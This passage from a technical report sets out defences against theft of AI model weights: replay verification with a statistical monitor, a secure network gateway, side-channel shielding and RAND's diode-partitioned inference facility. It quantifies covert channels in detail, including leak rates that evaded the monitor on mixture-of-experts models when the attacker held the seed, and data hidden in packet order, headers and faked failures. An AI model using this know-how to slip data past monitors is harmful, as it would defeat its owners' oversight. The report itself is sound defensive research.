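1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch above the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The highest plausible rate of such answers in honest traffic is q, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets from earlier answers. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a mismatch multiplies the stake by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If honest answers do exceed the threshold 10 percent of the time, the average multiplier is

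0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the gambler can't expect to gain anything from an honest server. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville shows that the chance of such a stake ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the game lasts.

The monitor averages its seven stakes and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent, which includes 0.5 percent for the chance that q was underestimated. This limit holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay similar to those used for calibration. A provider might have to recalibrate after every update, at a time when it is sure that the server is not leaking weights.

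The researchers tested the monitor on four models, using 1,000 simulated streams for each. Each stream had 250 answers drawn from a pool of 250. They tested attackers who knew the seed and attackers who didn't. The table gives the result for the fastest leak they tried with an attacker who knew the seed.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Without the seed: median answers before alarm | With the seed: leak in bits per token | With the seed: streams caught |
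|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught every attack without the seed and raised no alarm on any honest stream. At the answer lengths tested, about 130 to 740 bits would have leaked before a typical alarm. That is a negligible fraction of a model's weights, but it can be enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key.

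An attacker who has the seed can tell which mismatches will look like rounding differences. Even so, the monitor caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token from Qwen3-32B in every stream, after a median of 85 answers. It missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B every time. The two models with poor results both use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. Their honest answers contain three to four times as many mismatches, which makes leaked data easier to hide. This may be because small rounding differences send a token to a different expert, but four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

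An attack counts as missed if it causes no alarm within 250 answers, which a large provider produces in moments. Watching for longer may not help, because evidence accumulates only if mismatches occur more often than q. With 125 calibration answers, the method must assume that even a type of mismatch absent from them could occur in 5.6 percent of honest answers. With 100,000, the figure would be 0.007 percent. A provider with that much trusted data could probably detect slower leaks, but this hasn't been tested.

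Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier three-class rule, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. This flagged 98 to 100 percent of the honest 250-answer streams and none of the streams from an attacker who lacked the seed. The attacker used only tokens that the model scored highly, which the rule classes as suspicious rather than dangerous, while honest traffic occasionally contained a dangerous token. Rinberg and colleagues had left the alarm policy to the provider and never proposed reacting to a single token, so this result is evidence against the single-token alarm, not against replay.

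The result also helps settle the disputed false-positive rate. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rule raised an alarm in 98.4 percent of honest streams, about the share expected if four of the 250 honest answers contained a dangerous token. If each of those four answers contained only one, the false-positive rate is about one in 13,000 tokens, much closer to one in 10,000 than to one in 100.

### From bits per token to days

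At 0.03 bits per token, a rate the monitor missed on one model, copying the reference model takes

16 trillion bits / 0.03 ≈ 530 trillion tokens

The table converts this into time for four levels of output. The OpenAI and Google rows assume that a tenth of the tokens each company reported in 2025 were output. The last row uses an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second.

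| Output | Tokens per day | Whole model (2 TB) | One tenth (200 GB) | Compressed copy (40 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site sending 1 TB a day at 2 bytes per token | 0.5 trillion | 2.9 years | 107 days | 21 days |
| OpenAI's service for developers | 0.86 trillion | 1.7 years | 62 days | 12 days |
| Google | 3.3 trillion | 160 days | 16 days | 3.2 days |
| 200,000 GPUs at full capacity | 35 trillion | 15 days | 1.5 days | 7.4 hours |

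For one site, replay verification increases the time needed to steal the weights from days to years. It protects much less if a thief controls a very large provider's entire output or can use a heavily compressed copy. The 40-gigabyte copy is a pessimistic assumption. In the best-supported result from Brown and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters still worked at 1.15 bits per parameter. At that rate, the reference model would take up about 290 gigabytes.

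These times also assume that the thief can collect every answer. A thief who can't intercept other customers' traffic receives only the answers sent to accounts the thief controls. Brown and colleagues assume at most 200,000 such accounts among 100 million users, each receiving ten pages of text a day. Together, these accounts would receive about 1.3 billion tokens a day. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing the whole model would take about 1,100 years, and stealing the compressed copy would take 22 years. Identity checks on large customers make it harder to open so many accounts, so they work well with replay.

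Pictures would undo much of this protection. One 1.5-megabyte picture a day contains 50 times as many bits as the ten pages of text. None of these replay experiments covered pictures, sound or video. If a tenth of each picture's bits could hide data, as Brown and colleagues assume, the same accounts could collect the compressed copy in 32 hours. A developer could reduce this risk by generating pictures on separate machines that have no access to the large model's weights.

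### What the owner has to trust

Replay verification moves much of the trust from the inference servers to a smaller system. The verification server has to run its code correctly, and since it holds a copy of the weights, the owner has to keep it from leaking them. It needs to send only its verdicts, so its outbound cap can be extremely low. It also doesn't need to answer customers quickly, so the owner can keep its software simple and cut off most of its connections.

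The log must contain the answers that were sent out of the facility. If a compromised server could write its own log, it could record a legitimate answer and send a different one. The attacker must also be unable to predict which answers the verification server will check, or they could hide the stolen data in the others.

The seed needs the most care because an attacker who can choose it, or restart an answer until a convenient one comes up, can send information in answers that match perfectly. The owner therefore has to assign the seeds, limit retries and stop customers from choosing their own.

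Keeping the seed secret from the inference server would give the owner the stronger results in the table, with alarms after 6 to 14 checked answers. A separate, isolated machine could make the random draw so that the inference server never receives the seed, but this would add communication for every token. Ordinarily, the inference server makes the draw itself, so an owner should plan for an attacker who has the seed.

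Comparing only the output tokens with those from a trusted copy of the model misses some thefts. Distillation uses only genuine answers, so it produces no mismatch. If someone had trained the model to reveal its own weights, the trusted copy would produce the same answers. The comparison also misses data hidden in the timing of packets.

### Making honest machines agree

If honest machines always produced identical results, the owner could treat every mismatch as a fault or an attack. Ensuring identical results used to slow servers considerably. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a method for doing so, published in September 2025, cut a server's token output by about 61.5 percent, and a later version reduced the loss to about 34 percent. *LLM-42* (January 2026) suggested that such slowdowns might explain why providers used exact repetition mostly for debugging and verification.

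The slowdown has since become much smaller. A server chooses between different calculation routines depending on how busy it is, but many of the fast routines already give the same result for a request whatever else the server is processing. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps those routines and fixes the few values that determine the choice between them. On two models, each running on four GPUs, this increased the time per token by 4 to 17 percent, while the existing exact modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal.

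Xin and colleagues found that outputs generated for reinforcement learning with fixed seeds repeated bit for bit, even when the server grouped the requests differently. The results also matched when the researchers recomputed them from the finished text, as a verification server does. One of the two models was Qwen3-30B-A3B, on which the pooled monitor had missed every attack by an attacker who had the seed. Exact replay should leave such an attacker no way to disguise mismatches, but the researchers didn't test it against an attack.

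An exact comparison requires the verification server to have the same hardware, software version and settings as the inference server, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the inference software can probably use it against both. A verification server with different, simpler software would be harder to attack with the same flaw, but it would have to tolerate rounding differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests reproducing the hardware's behaviour in deterministic software, which could allow exact comparison with independent hardware and software. This would probably be slow, so the owner could check only a small sample.

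### Applying the tests to research traffic

All of these attack tests used chatbot answers. Rinberg and colleagues list development systems, such as machines for fine-tuning and building software, among the routes a thief might use, but don't test them. There appear to be no published detection experiments on code, training metrics or activations leaving an AI cluster. A developer can still calculate how much data each output could hide and choose a treatment accordingly. The replay figures in this table assume 0.03 hidden bits per token.

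| Output | Treatment | Capacity before | Capacity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation text | Replay | 5.6 GB | 5.3 MB |
| One-page plan written by a model | Replay | 4 KB | 30 bits |
| Loss curve with 10,000 values | Round to 10 bits | 40 KB | 12.5 KB |
| Metrics from a 40-day training run | Average over ten steps and round | 1.4 GB | 44 MB |
| Code change written by a person | Review | 20 KB | Up to 20 KB |
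| Activations for a million tokens | Keep inside | 875 GB | None |
| Fine-tuned copy of the reference model | Keep inside | 2 TB | None |

#### Outputs that a trusted machine can regenerate

The trusted machine can replay model answers from an evaluation if the laboratory records the prompts and seeds. It can then check the answers and grade them itself, so the outbound score is one it computed. A fixed-format score can carry only about 21 bits, so the main benefit of replay for such scores is protection against false results.

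Replay makes a much bigger difference to full transcripts. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 380,000 sets of 5.6 gigabytes to move the whole reference model, compared with 357 without replay. The laboratory would have to check each set before releasing it, because detecting a leak afterwards wouldn't recover the data. Checking before release is easier here than on a public service, where customers expect an answer within seconds.

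#### Outputs to round or summarise

A loss curve shows how a model's prediction error changes during training. Its capacity in bytes is

number of values × bits per value / 8

so 10,000 values take up 40 kilobytes at the usual 32 bits and 12.5 kilobytes at 10 bits. Ten bits allow 1,024 levels. If the loss lies between 1 and 3, the levels are about 0.002 apart, which is fine enough for most charts. Averaging every ten values before rounding reduces the curve to 1.25 kilobytes.

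A guard has to enforce the rounding, because compromised training software could ignore it. As with fixed-format scores, the limit then holds even if an attacker chooses every value. Researchers who need to compare two runs more precisely can calculate the difference inside the cluster and send out only that number.

The same treatment reduces a 40-day run's metrics from 1.4 gigabytes to 44 megabytes. A thief who controlled all the metrics would need more than 900 such runs to send out the 40-gigabyte compressed copy, compared with 29 at full precision.

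#### Outputs that need another approach

Code written by a person has no single correct version that a machine could recompute, and rounding the code would break it. A 20-kilobyte change can therefore hide up to 160,000 bits, less whatever a reviewer would notice. Code written by an AI agent is easier to check if the laboratory has logged every request to the model and every answer, because the trusted machine can replay the answers. The same change, at about 5,000 tokens, could then hide roughly 150 bits. This works only if the released file contains exactly what the model wrote, so a person's later edits would still need review.

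Activations are different because a trusted machine can recompute them from the weights and the input text, but their volume still leaves room to hide data. If rounding left one bit of each 16-bit number uncertain, someone could hide about 55 gigabytes in the activations for a million tokens, more than the compressed copy of the model. Exact replay would prevent this, but genuine activations also reveal information about the weights that produced them, so the laboratory should keep them inside even with exact replay.

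A trusted machine could in principle repeat a fine-tuning run and confirm that the resulting weights are genuine. That wouldn't make them safe to release, since a fine-tuned copy of the reference model is as valuable to a thief as the original.

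## The Oxford gateway design for headers and timing

Replay verification checks the words of an answer, but the network packets that deliver the answer can also carry hidden data in their order, timing and headers (the addressing information at the front of each packet). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya and four colleagues, describes a "Secure Gateway Device" that removes most of these ways to hide data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the design in April 2026.

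Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway to verify international agreements on AI. A country might promise that a data centre runs only declared work, and a rival country's auditor would need to check this without seeing customers' data or trade secrets. Neither side trusts the other's equipment. The owner of model weights faces different opponents, such as intruders, dishonest employees or the model itself. But both cases involve suspect machines behind a few monitored links, so much of the design can serve either purpose.

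### A packet's path through the gateway

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model. Every link between the cluster and the outside world runs through a gateway, and the question passes through these steps:

1. The packet arrives encrypted. A server at the edge of the facility, on the outer side of the gateway, decrypts it.
2. The gateway rewrites the header fields that a sender can choose freely. It sets unused padding to zero, replaces values such as port numbers with random ones, and keeps a table of the originals so that replies reach the right program. Researchers call a device that cleans traffic in this way an active warden.
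3. The gateway holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule.
4. It computes a hash of the packet's content and sends only the hash to the auditor, over a separate fibre.
5. The packet continues to the server that runs the model. The answer returns by the same route, and the edge server encrypts it for the customer.

An owner protecting model weights is mostly concerned with outgoing answers. Having the edge server handle encryption helps, because a compromised machine could hide data in the random-looking keys that encryption uses, and the edge server never holds the weights. The design also lets traffic stay encrypted inside the cluster, with the gateway hashing the encrypted bytes. An owner should avoid that option because a guard can't inspect encrypted answers and a compressor can't shrink them.

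The edge server could also add the packaging that chatbot services usually wrap around each streamed token, so that only the tokens would have to cross the boundary. The packaging takes about 200 bytes per token. A site that produces half a trillion tokens a day would send out 1 terabyte at 2 bytes per token, but about 100 terabytes with the packaging. An outbound cap high enough for that traffic would also be high enough to send out the reference model in 29 minutes. The packaging also includes an identifier and a time, which a compromised server could use to hide data.

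### How much the headers can hide

When a machine in the cluster opens a connection, it typically picks a port number from a range of 28,232. TCP also numbers the bytes it sends, starting from a 32-bit value that the machine chooses. Together these two fields can hold

log₂ 28,232 + 32 ≈ 46.8 bits

per connection. At 1,000 new connections a second, that comes to 47 kilobits per second, enough to leak the reference model in about 11 years or a 40-gigabyte compressed copy in 79 days. At 100,000 connections a second, the whole model would take 40 days.

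Rewriting the fields closes this channel, but the gateway has to keep track of its changes. If it changes the starting number, it has to shift every later number in that connection by the same amount and shift the acknowledgements back. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection, so 200,000 simultaneous connections would need only 40 megabytes. A guard's protocol break also removes the original headers, and traffic through a one-way diode doesn't use TCP. The gateway is therefore most useful on two-way links that carry customers' traffic.

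### Random values and optical splitters

The replacement values have to be random, because an outsider who can predict TCP's starting numbers may be able to hijack connections. Random values are harder to check than fixed ones, and whoever generates them could use them to send messages.

In the Oxford design, the owner and the auditor generate the values together. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, for example by sending the other side a hash. Both devices then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them bit by bit with the ⊕ operation used in error correction:

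1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

Each device has to commit to its number before it sees the other's, so neither can steer the result. The result is random if at least one of the two numbers is random. The devices prepare long lists of values in advance and the gateway uses them strictly in order, so no packet has to wait.

The owner and the auditor can both check the gateway's output through optical splitters. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light passes into the second fibre. It has no electronics, and someone who receives the copy can't alter the original. The owner puts a splitter on the fibre to the auditor, recomputes every hash and confirms that nothing else is leaving. The owner's device also retransmits the hashes at regular times, in case the auditor's equipment encodes information in their timing. The auditor uses another splitter to check that the owner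 hasn't changed the hashes.

An owner with no outside auditor can leave out the hash link, which removes one outward route. The joint random numbers and the splitters still help protect against equipment tampered with before delivery. The owner could buy the gateway from one supplier and the device that checks it from another, and have each contribute random numbers, so that an attacker would need to compromise both. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* recommends similar redundancy and suggests hardware that reads only packet headers and does not interpret the content. Such a device gives an attacker very little to exploit.

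### Timing and order

A compromised server could signal by sending some packets slightly early and others slightly late, or by varying the light in the fibre in ways that ordinary receivers ignore. The gateway turns the light into an electrical signal, stores the packets and retransmits them with its own laser, which removes these variations.

The number of packets can still carry information. A 100-gigabit link can carry 62.5 million packets of 200 bytes every second, or 625,000 in a 10-millisecond buffer period. By choosing how many to send in each period, an attacker could signal up to

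log₂ 625,000 ≈ 19 bits

or about 1.9 kilobits per second. The reference model would take more than 260 years to leak this way.

The order of the packets is a bigger problem. If 1,000 connections each send one packet per period, the packets can leave in 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 orders. The choice of order can carry about 8,500 bits per period, or 850 kilobits per second, to someone who watches the outgoing link. At that rate the reference model would leak in 217 days and the 40-gigabyte copy in just over four days.

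Cankaya and colleagues propose that the gateway send a fixed number of packets for each connection in every period, always in the same order. An attacker could then signal only by opening and closing connections, which is much slower. When a connection has nothing to send, the gateway would have to fill the gap with a dummy packet. It should create the dummies itself, because a compromised server could put model weights in them. Customers would hardly notice the 10-millisecond delay, which is at most about the time a model takes to produce one token.

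### Keeping the records

The hashes let an auditor pick any past moment and ask for the data behind it. The owner must then produce data that gives the same hash, inside a secure facility that checks the data without showing it to the auditor.

For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, storing one hash per token takes 200 petabytes a year, and storing the content with all its packaging takes another 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for the content would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1 percent of such a data centre's cost. Hashing 100 packets at a time would reduce the hashes to 2 petabytes, and storing only the tokens would reduce the content to about 13 petabytes, as long as software can rebuild the packaging exactly.

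Hashing packets in groups also protects customers' privacy. A language model has about 200,000 possible tokens, so if each hash covered a single token in an otherwise predictable packet, anyone with the log could hash every possible token and recover the text. The paper recommends putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

These records mainly help an owner guarding weights by making replay more trustworthy. If the gateway hashes what leaves, the verification server can detect whether a compromised server has logged a different answer from the one it sent.

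### Why the content stays out of reach

The gateway doesn't evaluate or change a packet's content, so a piece of the model's weights produces a valid hash just as a poem does. The gateway can rewrite a port number because the number means nothing to the customer, but rewriting an answer could change its meaning. Finding data hidden in an answer's wording therefore still requires replay.

Even with replay, the content remains by far the largest leak. Cankaya and colleagues assume that 0.1 bits per token would get past the check, slightly more than Rinberg and colleagues measured. On 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, this comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to leak the reference model in 4.6 days. This worst case assumes that the attacker controls every answer and can collect them all.

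One of their suggested remedies is to have the gateway choose each token. The model would send it about 50 candidates with their scores, and the gateway would add a little noise and pick one. They estimate that this would add less than 0.02 percent to the time per token. Nobody appears to have tested the idea, and replay would still be needed because a compromised server could send false scores to force a particular choice.

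Broken connections are a much smaller channel. Judging by hardware failures during the training of Meta's Llama 3, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. An attacker could fake failures at that rate and encode data in the choice of token at which each answer stops. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, each break can carry 13 bits, or about 1,250 bits a day. The owner can watch for unusual failure rates, and the gateway could insert random breaks of its own.

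### Tolerating a small leak

Cleaning the cables achieves little if data can leave by radio, through the power lines or as vibration in the cooling pipes. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveys such routes and argues that an agreement could tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second. Its example is a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each:

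560 billion bits / 5,000 bits per second ≈ 3.5 years

Accepting a small leak makes protection much cheaper. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate of a channel as

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the range of frequencies available, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. To limit a 1-gigahertz radio channel to 1 kilobit per second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. The defender can achieve this with a fairly simple metal enclosure and a jammer that raises the noise, and doesn't need a perfect shield. MIRI estimates that materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a unit of eight server racks, at most about 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. These figures come from a three-week survey of the literature, and the proposed defences still need a prototype and adversarial testing.

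The argument depends on what happens when someone gets caught. A country that cheats on an agreement loses if the other side detects it even once, so inspectors can keep adding chances of detection. But a thief who has already copied the weights has succeeded, even if the owner finds out the next day. MIRI itself contrasts its case with guarding a secret in this way.

This table applies the estimated leaks to the reference model and to a 256-bit encryption key.

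| Leak | Rate | Whole model (2 TB) | Compressed copy (40 GB) | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers before rewriting, 1,000 connections a second | 47 kbps | 11 years | 79 days | 5 milliseconds |
| Packet order before the fix, 1,000 connections | 850 kbps | 217 days | 4.3 days | 10 milliseconds |
| Number of packets per period, before the fix | 1.9 kbps | 263 years | 5.3 years | 0.14 seconds |
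| Faked failures | 1,250 bits a day | 35 million years | 700,000 years | 5 hours |
| Answers under replay, 200,000 GPUs | 40 Mbps | 4.6 days | 2.2 hours | Microseconds |
| MIRI's example | 5 kbps | 101 years | 2 years | 0.05 seconds |

A total leak of 5 kilobits per second looks tolerable for the weights, though a thief who can use the compressed copy would have it in two years, which is a thin margin. But MIRI's defences are built around individual units of eight racks. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs has about 350 such units, and if each leaked 5 kilobits per second, the total would be 1.7 megabits per second. An attacker who collected all of it would have the reference model in 107 days and the compressed copy in two days. An owner therefore has to set the limit for the whole facility and divide it among the units.

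As with an outbound cap, a leak that is tolerable for model weights is still too much for an encryption key, which even faked failures could reveal within a day. Cankaya similarly calls for much stricter shielding in the secure facility where an auditor's machines would check the owner's data, because those machines can read model weights and a leak of just a few bits could matter. The shielding is affordable because the facility might need only three racks. An owner could also shield the few machines that hold encryption keys this way.

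### Prototypes, speed and cost

Nobody appears to have built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits per second. They expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the materials costing less than the engineers' time. The device could consist of one inference server, one gateway and one verification server.

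Other groups have built some of the parts. According to Cankaya, the most advanced active warden is NetWarden, a reprogrammed network switch from researchers at Rice University. It ran at 100 gigabits per second and tracked 200,000 connections. Cankaya thinks an international agreement would need a warden implemented directly in an FPGA, which is easier to protect against tampering in the supply chain, but knows of no such warden. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of the same proposal, lists building one among the engineering problems most ready to be worked on.

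The fullest published speed tests cover the hashing. In *Network Traffic Hashing*, the engineering company Amodo Design describes sending traffic over a 400-gigabit link to a server with a 32-core processor. The server could hash packets of 1,500 bytes or more as they arrived, but it fell behind with packets of 64 to 512 bytes, which is another reason to avoid sending one token per packet. A specialised network processor reached only 162 gigabits per second because it had to move all the data through its memory twice.

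The fastest functions in the test use a secret key, so a second device can check the hashes only if it has the key too. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes. Amodo Design plans to try an FPGA next, because a full server on every link would take up too much space in a large data centre.

| Device | Function | Speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford gateway | Rewriting, re-timing and hashing | 39 Mbps | Python simulation |
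| NetWarden | Rewriting and re-timing | 100 Gbps | Research prototype |
| Amodo Design, server | Hashing | About 400 Gbps with large packets | Test bench |
| Amodo Design, network processor | Hashing | 162 Gbps | Test bench |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also mention a 2025 tap prototype by Ulyssean but do not give its speed. Taps that only copy traffic are common commercial products. Garland Technology's SelectTAP Fiber Modular Chassis is a passive tap for links of up to 800 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to record and timestamp its traffic.

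At full scale, the hardware would be cheap compared with the cluster. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), Cankaya estimates that 200,000 GPUs would send customers about 600 gigabits per second, including packaging. Equipment for 100 times that traffic would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 percent of the data centre's cost. This cost estimate covers network chips and optical parts, but not engineering, security testing or guards. Cankaya also roughly estimates that 100 bits per second of covert bandwidth would remain, and calls for tests on real traffic. That figure can't include data hidden in answers, which could leak hundreds of thousands of times faster.

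An owner guarding weights needs much less speed. Even with clean headers, a link that carries 600 gigabits per second can deliver the reference model in 27 seconds, so the owner would want a far lower cap. A site that sends 1 terabyte of text a day averages 6.8 megabits per second if it compresses its answers, and a training cluster might send only 10 kilobits per second. Even the Python simulation was faster than that. The owner could therefore choose slow, simple hardware that is easier to inspect, and put most of the effort into having specialists attack it before it goes into service.

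## RAND's secure inference data centre

A clean, slow link protects the weights only if they cannot leave the building any other way. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a facility designed around that condition. The facility would only run a trained model for its users, and RAND intends it to meet SL5, a level it considered out of reach in 2024. RAND now considers such a facility possible with proven technologies. Its restrictions would suit a few thousand government users much better than the customers of a public chatbot.

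### A building with one job

The design divides the facility's systems into strictly separated partitions. Data diodes enforce one-way flow, and formally verified protocols govern the messages that pass between partitions. RAND aims to keep the model weights, algorithms and users' data secret and to prevent tampering. It wants the facility to have only the features it needs, and recommends formal methods (mathematical proofs of how a system behaves) for the most critical parts.

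*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) appears to describe an earlier stage of the same work. Steve Comer, who works on AI security at RAND, and William Young began with the losses a data centre must prevent, whereas many security teams begin with a list of known attacks. They drew up a generic process, cut the steps and features it didn't need, and defined how each remaining part has to behave. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential.

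The data centre resembles a factory with custom equipment, fixed software and no networking. Few people work on site, and the operator restricts what comes in. The service is intermittent, and users have to tolerate delays. RAND's August summary similarly lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

Fixed software is realistic for inference because the same program handles every query. Reviewers can spend months on one version, while researchers on a training cluster change their code every day. Restricting physical access keeps anyone from laying a second cable next to the diodes.

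Someone still has to repair the machines, but a small facility might need few visits. A group of 72 GPUs would have about one failure a month at the rate Cankaya and colleagues derived from Meta's training of Llama 3. An operator with spare machines could switch off a broken one and leave it until the next scheduled visit.

### From question to answer

RAND's summary names the parts of the design but doesn't set out the route of a request. Suppose an analyst at a public health agency asks the model to compare two explanations for an outbreak. One arrangement that fits RAND's description would work like this:

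1. The analyst's computer sends the question to a server outside the protected area. The server confirms who the analyst is, ends the network connection and puts the text into a fixed format with a request number.
2. A diode carries the question to a checking partition. A program there rejects anything in the wrong format and screens the text for attempts to manipulate the model.
3. A one-way link carries the approved question to the inference partition, where the GPUs hold the weights. The model writes its answer there.
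4. The answer goes over another one-way link to a release partition. Software there checks its length and format, and can compare it with the result of replay verification.
5. An outward diode carries the answer to the outside server, which uses the request number to return it to the analyst.

New weights would arrive by a separate route. The replay machine would have its own partition.

If a question gets lost in the inward diode, nothing on the high side can report the loss. But if no answer arrives within the expected time, the outside server can resend the question with the same number. The answer therefore also serves as an acknowledgement, so the facility does not need an extra return channel for one.

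The partitions limit what an attacker gains from a single flaw. An attacker might use a specially written question to take over the program in the checking partition, but that machine has no weights. The attacker would then need a second flaw to get into the inference partition and a third to get past the release checks, and could send only short messages in a fixed format.

The owner would also have to cap the speed of the outward link, because a 10-gigabit diode could carry the reference model out in 27 minutes. RAND's summary gives no figure for the cap.

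### What a proof about a protocol covers

A protocol is a set of rules for which messages each side may send and when. A proof can show that no sequence of messages ever breaks a chosen rule. For the release partition, an obvious rule is that the system releases an answer a only if the checker has approved it:

released(a) ⇒ approved(a)

Testers can try millions of message sequences and still miss the one that breaks this rule. A proof covers every sequence, including those with duplicate messages, messages in the wrong order and messages that arrive while a machine is restarting. Other useful rules would be that every answer goes to the person who asked and that nobody can change an answer after approval.

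A proof about the rules alone doesn't show that the software follows them. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project that RAND's AI security centre conceived and funded to address this gap. The companies Galois and Math, Inc. are using AI tools to try to verify about 1,200 lines of code in WireGuard, a program for encrypted network connections that is part of Linux. The lines handle the handshake, in which two computers agree on encryption keys.

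If the project succeeds, a machine-checked proof will show that this code follows its specification and is memory safe, which rules out a common type of bug that lets attackers take over a program. The handshake needs messages in both directions, so it couldn't run over a single diode. The project therefore matters more as a test of whether verification is becoming quick enough to use on working software.

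The release rule also depends on what the checker approves. If a compromised inference server hides part of the weights in a well-formed answer, the checker may approve the answer, and the system will then release it without breaking the rule. As with the verified microkernel in vCDS, the proof usually doesn't cover timing signals, tampered hardware, or a technician connecting two partitions with a cable.

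### Why RAND's conclusion changed

In its 2024 report, RAND assumed that common uses of frontier models require high availability online, usually through an API, which makes the models hard to isolate. RAND therefore proposed a new kind of hardware security module for production models and called for more research before anyone relied on it.

The 2026 design drops that assumption and serves people who can accept limited connections and, if it follows Comer and Young, delays and interruptions. This makes the problem much easier, and the diodes and verified software the design needs already exist. The two reports are therefore compatible. An organisation may be able to build an SL5 facility for a small group today, while SL5 protection for a large public service remains an open problem.

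The term "proven technologies" fits the parts of the design better than the whole, because nobody appears to have built a complete facility of this kind. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, and some of that work has begun. *Gabriel Kulp*, a profile of a RAND fellow by the research training programme MATS, mentions new work to build and test prototypes of secure computing infrastructure. A prototype would show whether the diodes, checks and GPUs work together at a useful speed, but experienced attackers would have to test it to show whether it comes close to SL5.

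RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Government users are obvious targets for foreign intelligence services, and they are few enough for an operator to know each one. An emergency agency may need a model that still works after an attack on ordinary online services and that nobody has tampered with. Because service would be intermittent, the model could help such an agency analyse a new pathogen over several hours, but it would be a poor choice for directing ambulances.

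### Models on classified networks

Military users already work with frontier models on isolated networks. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon uses commercial frontier models in classified and unclassified systems. After a dispute with Anthropic over how it could use the company's models, the Pentagon began moving its classified AI work to other suppliers. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said on September 10 that about 90 percent had already moved. Users of Maven, a military system supplied by Palantir, now have newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

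These systems avoid the hardest part of running a public service. When an analyst on a secret network questions a model on the same network, neither the question nor the answer has to cross to a less sensitive domain. The network can therefore carry long answers and pictures at full speed without opening a route to the internet. An answer sent to an unclassified network has to pass through a guard, like any other secret document.

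This doesn't protect the weights from people inside the network. A classified network can have many users and connect many buildings, so an employee who reached the model's servers might copy the weights to another machine on the network. RAND's design could add a second boundary by connecting the facility to the classified network through the facility's own diodes and capped link. A thief would then have to get past both boundaries, as with the Weight Enclaves proposed by Thiergart and colleagues.

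Vincent's interviews also suggest how much restrictions can slow work. One official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of a programming interface, agent-building tools and email access in GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform. This is one person's estimate, and a twelvefold difference is probably not typical. But a sealed facility would make the same features difficult to provide for technical reasons.

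### Ten thousand users on a slow link

Suppose 10,000 officials each ask ten questions a day, and an average answer is 4 kilobytes, or about 1,000 tokens. The answers total 400 megabytes a day, an average of 37 kilobits per second. If a small language model compresses them to 7.3 percent of their size, the average drops to 2.7 kilobits per second. That fits within a cap of 10 kilobits per second. Copying the whole reference model at the capped rate would take 51 years.

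Demand isn't constant, however. If a fifth of the questions arrive in the busiest hour, the compressed answers take 78 minutes to send at 10 kilobits per second, so the last ones arrive about 18 minutes late. This would irritate people used to a chatbot, but it may be acceptable to an analyst writing a report. A service whose users can tolerate delay can therefore have a much lower cap.

With only 100,000 answers a day, the operator could also replay each one before releasing it. If a thief can hide 0.03 bits in each token undetected, the answers leak about 3 million bits a day. At that rate, collecting even the 40-gigabyte compressed copy would take about 290 years.

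A large public service that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day from one site would have to split that output across about 680 facilities to keep each below 10 kilobits per second, even after compression. A thief with access to ten of them could take a different piece of the compressed copy from each and finish in 37 days instead of a year.

The kind of output matters as much as the number of users:

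| Output | Size | Time at 10 kbps | Time at 1 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed text answer | 292 bytes | 0.2 seconds | 2 milliseconds |
| Uncompressed text answer | 4 KB | 3 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Likelihoods of 20 possible tokens at each position | 80 KB | 64 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Picture | 1.5 MB | 20 minutes | 12 seconds |
| One minute of video at 5 Mbps | 37.5 MB | 8 hours | 5 minutes |
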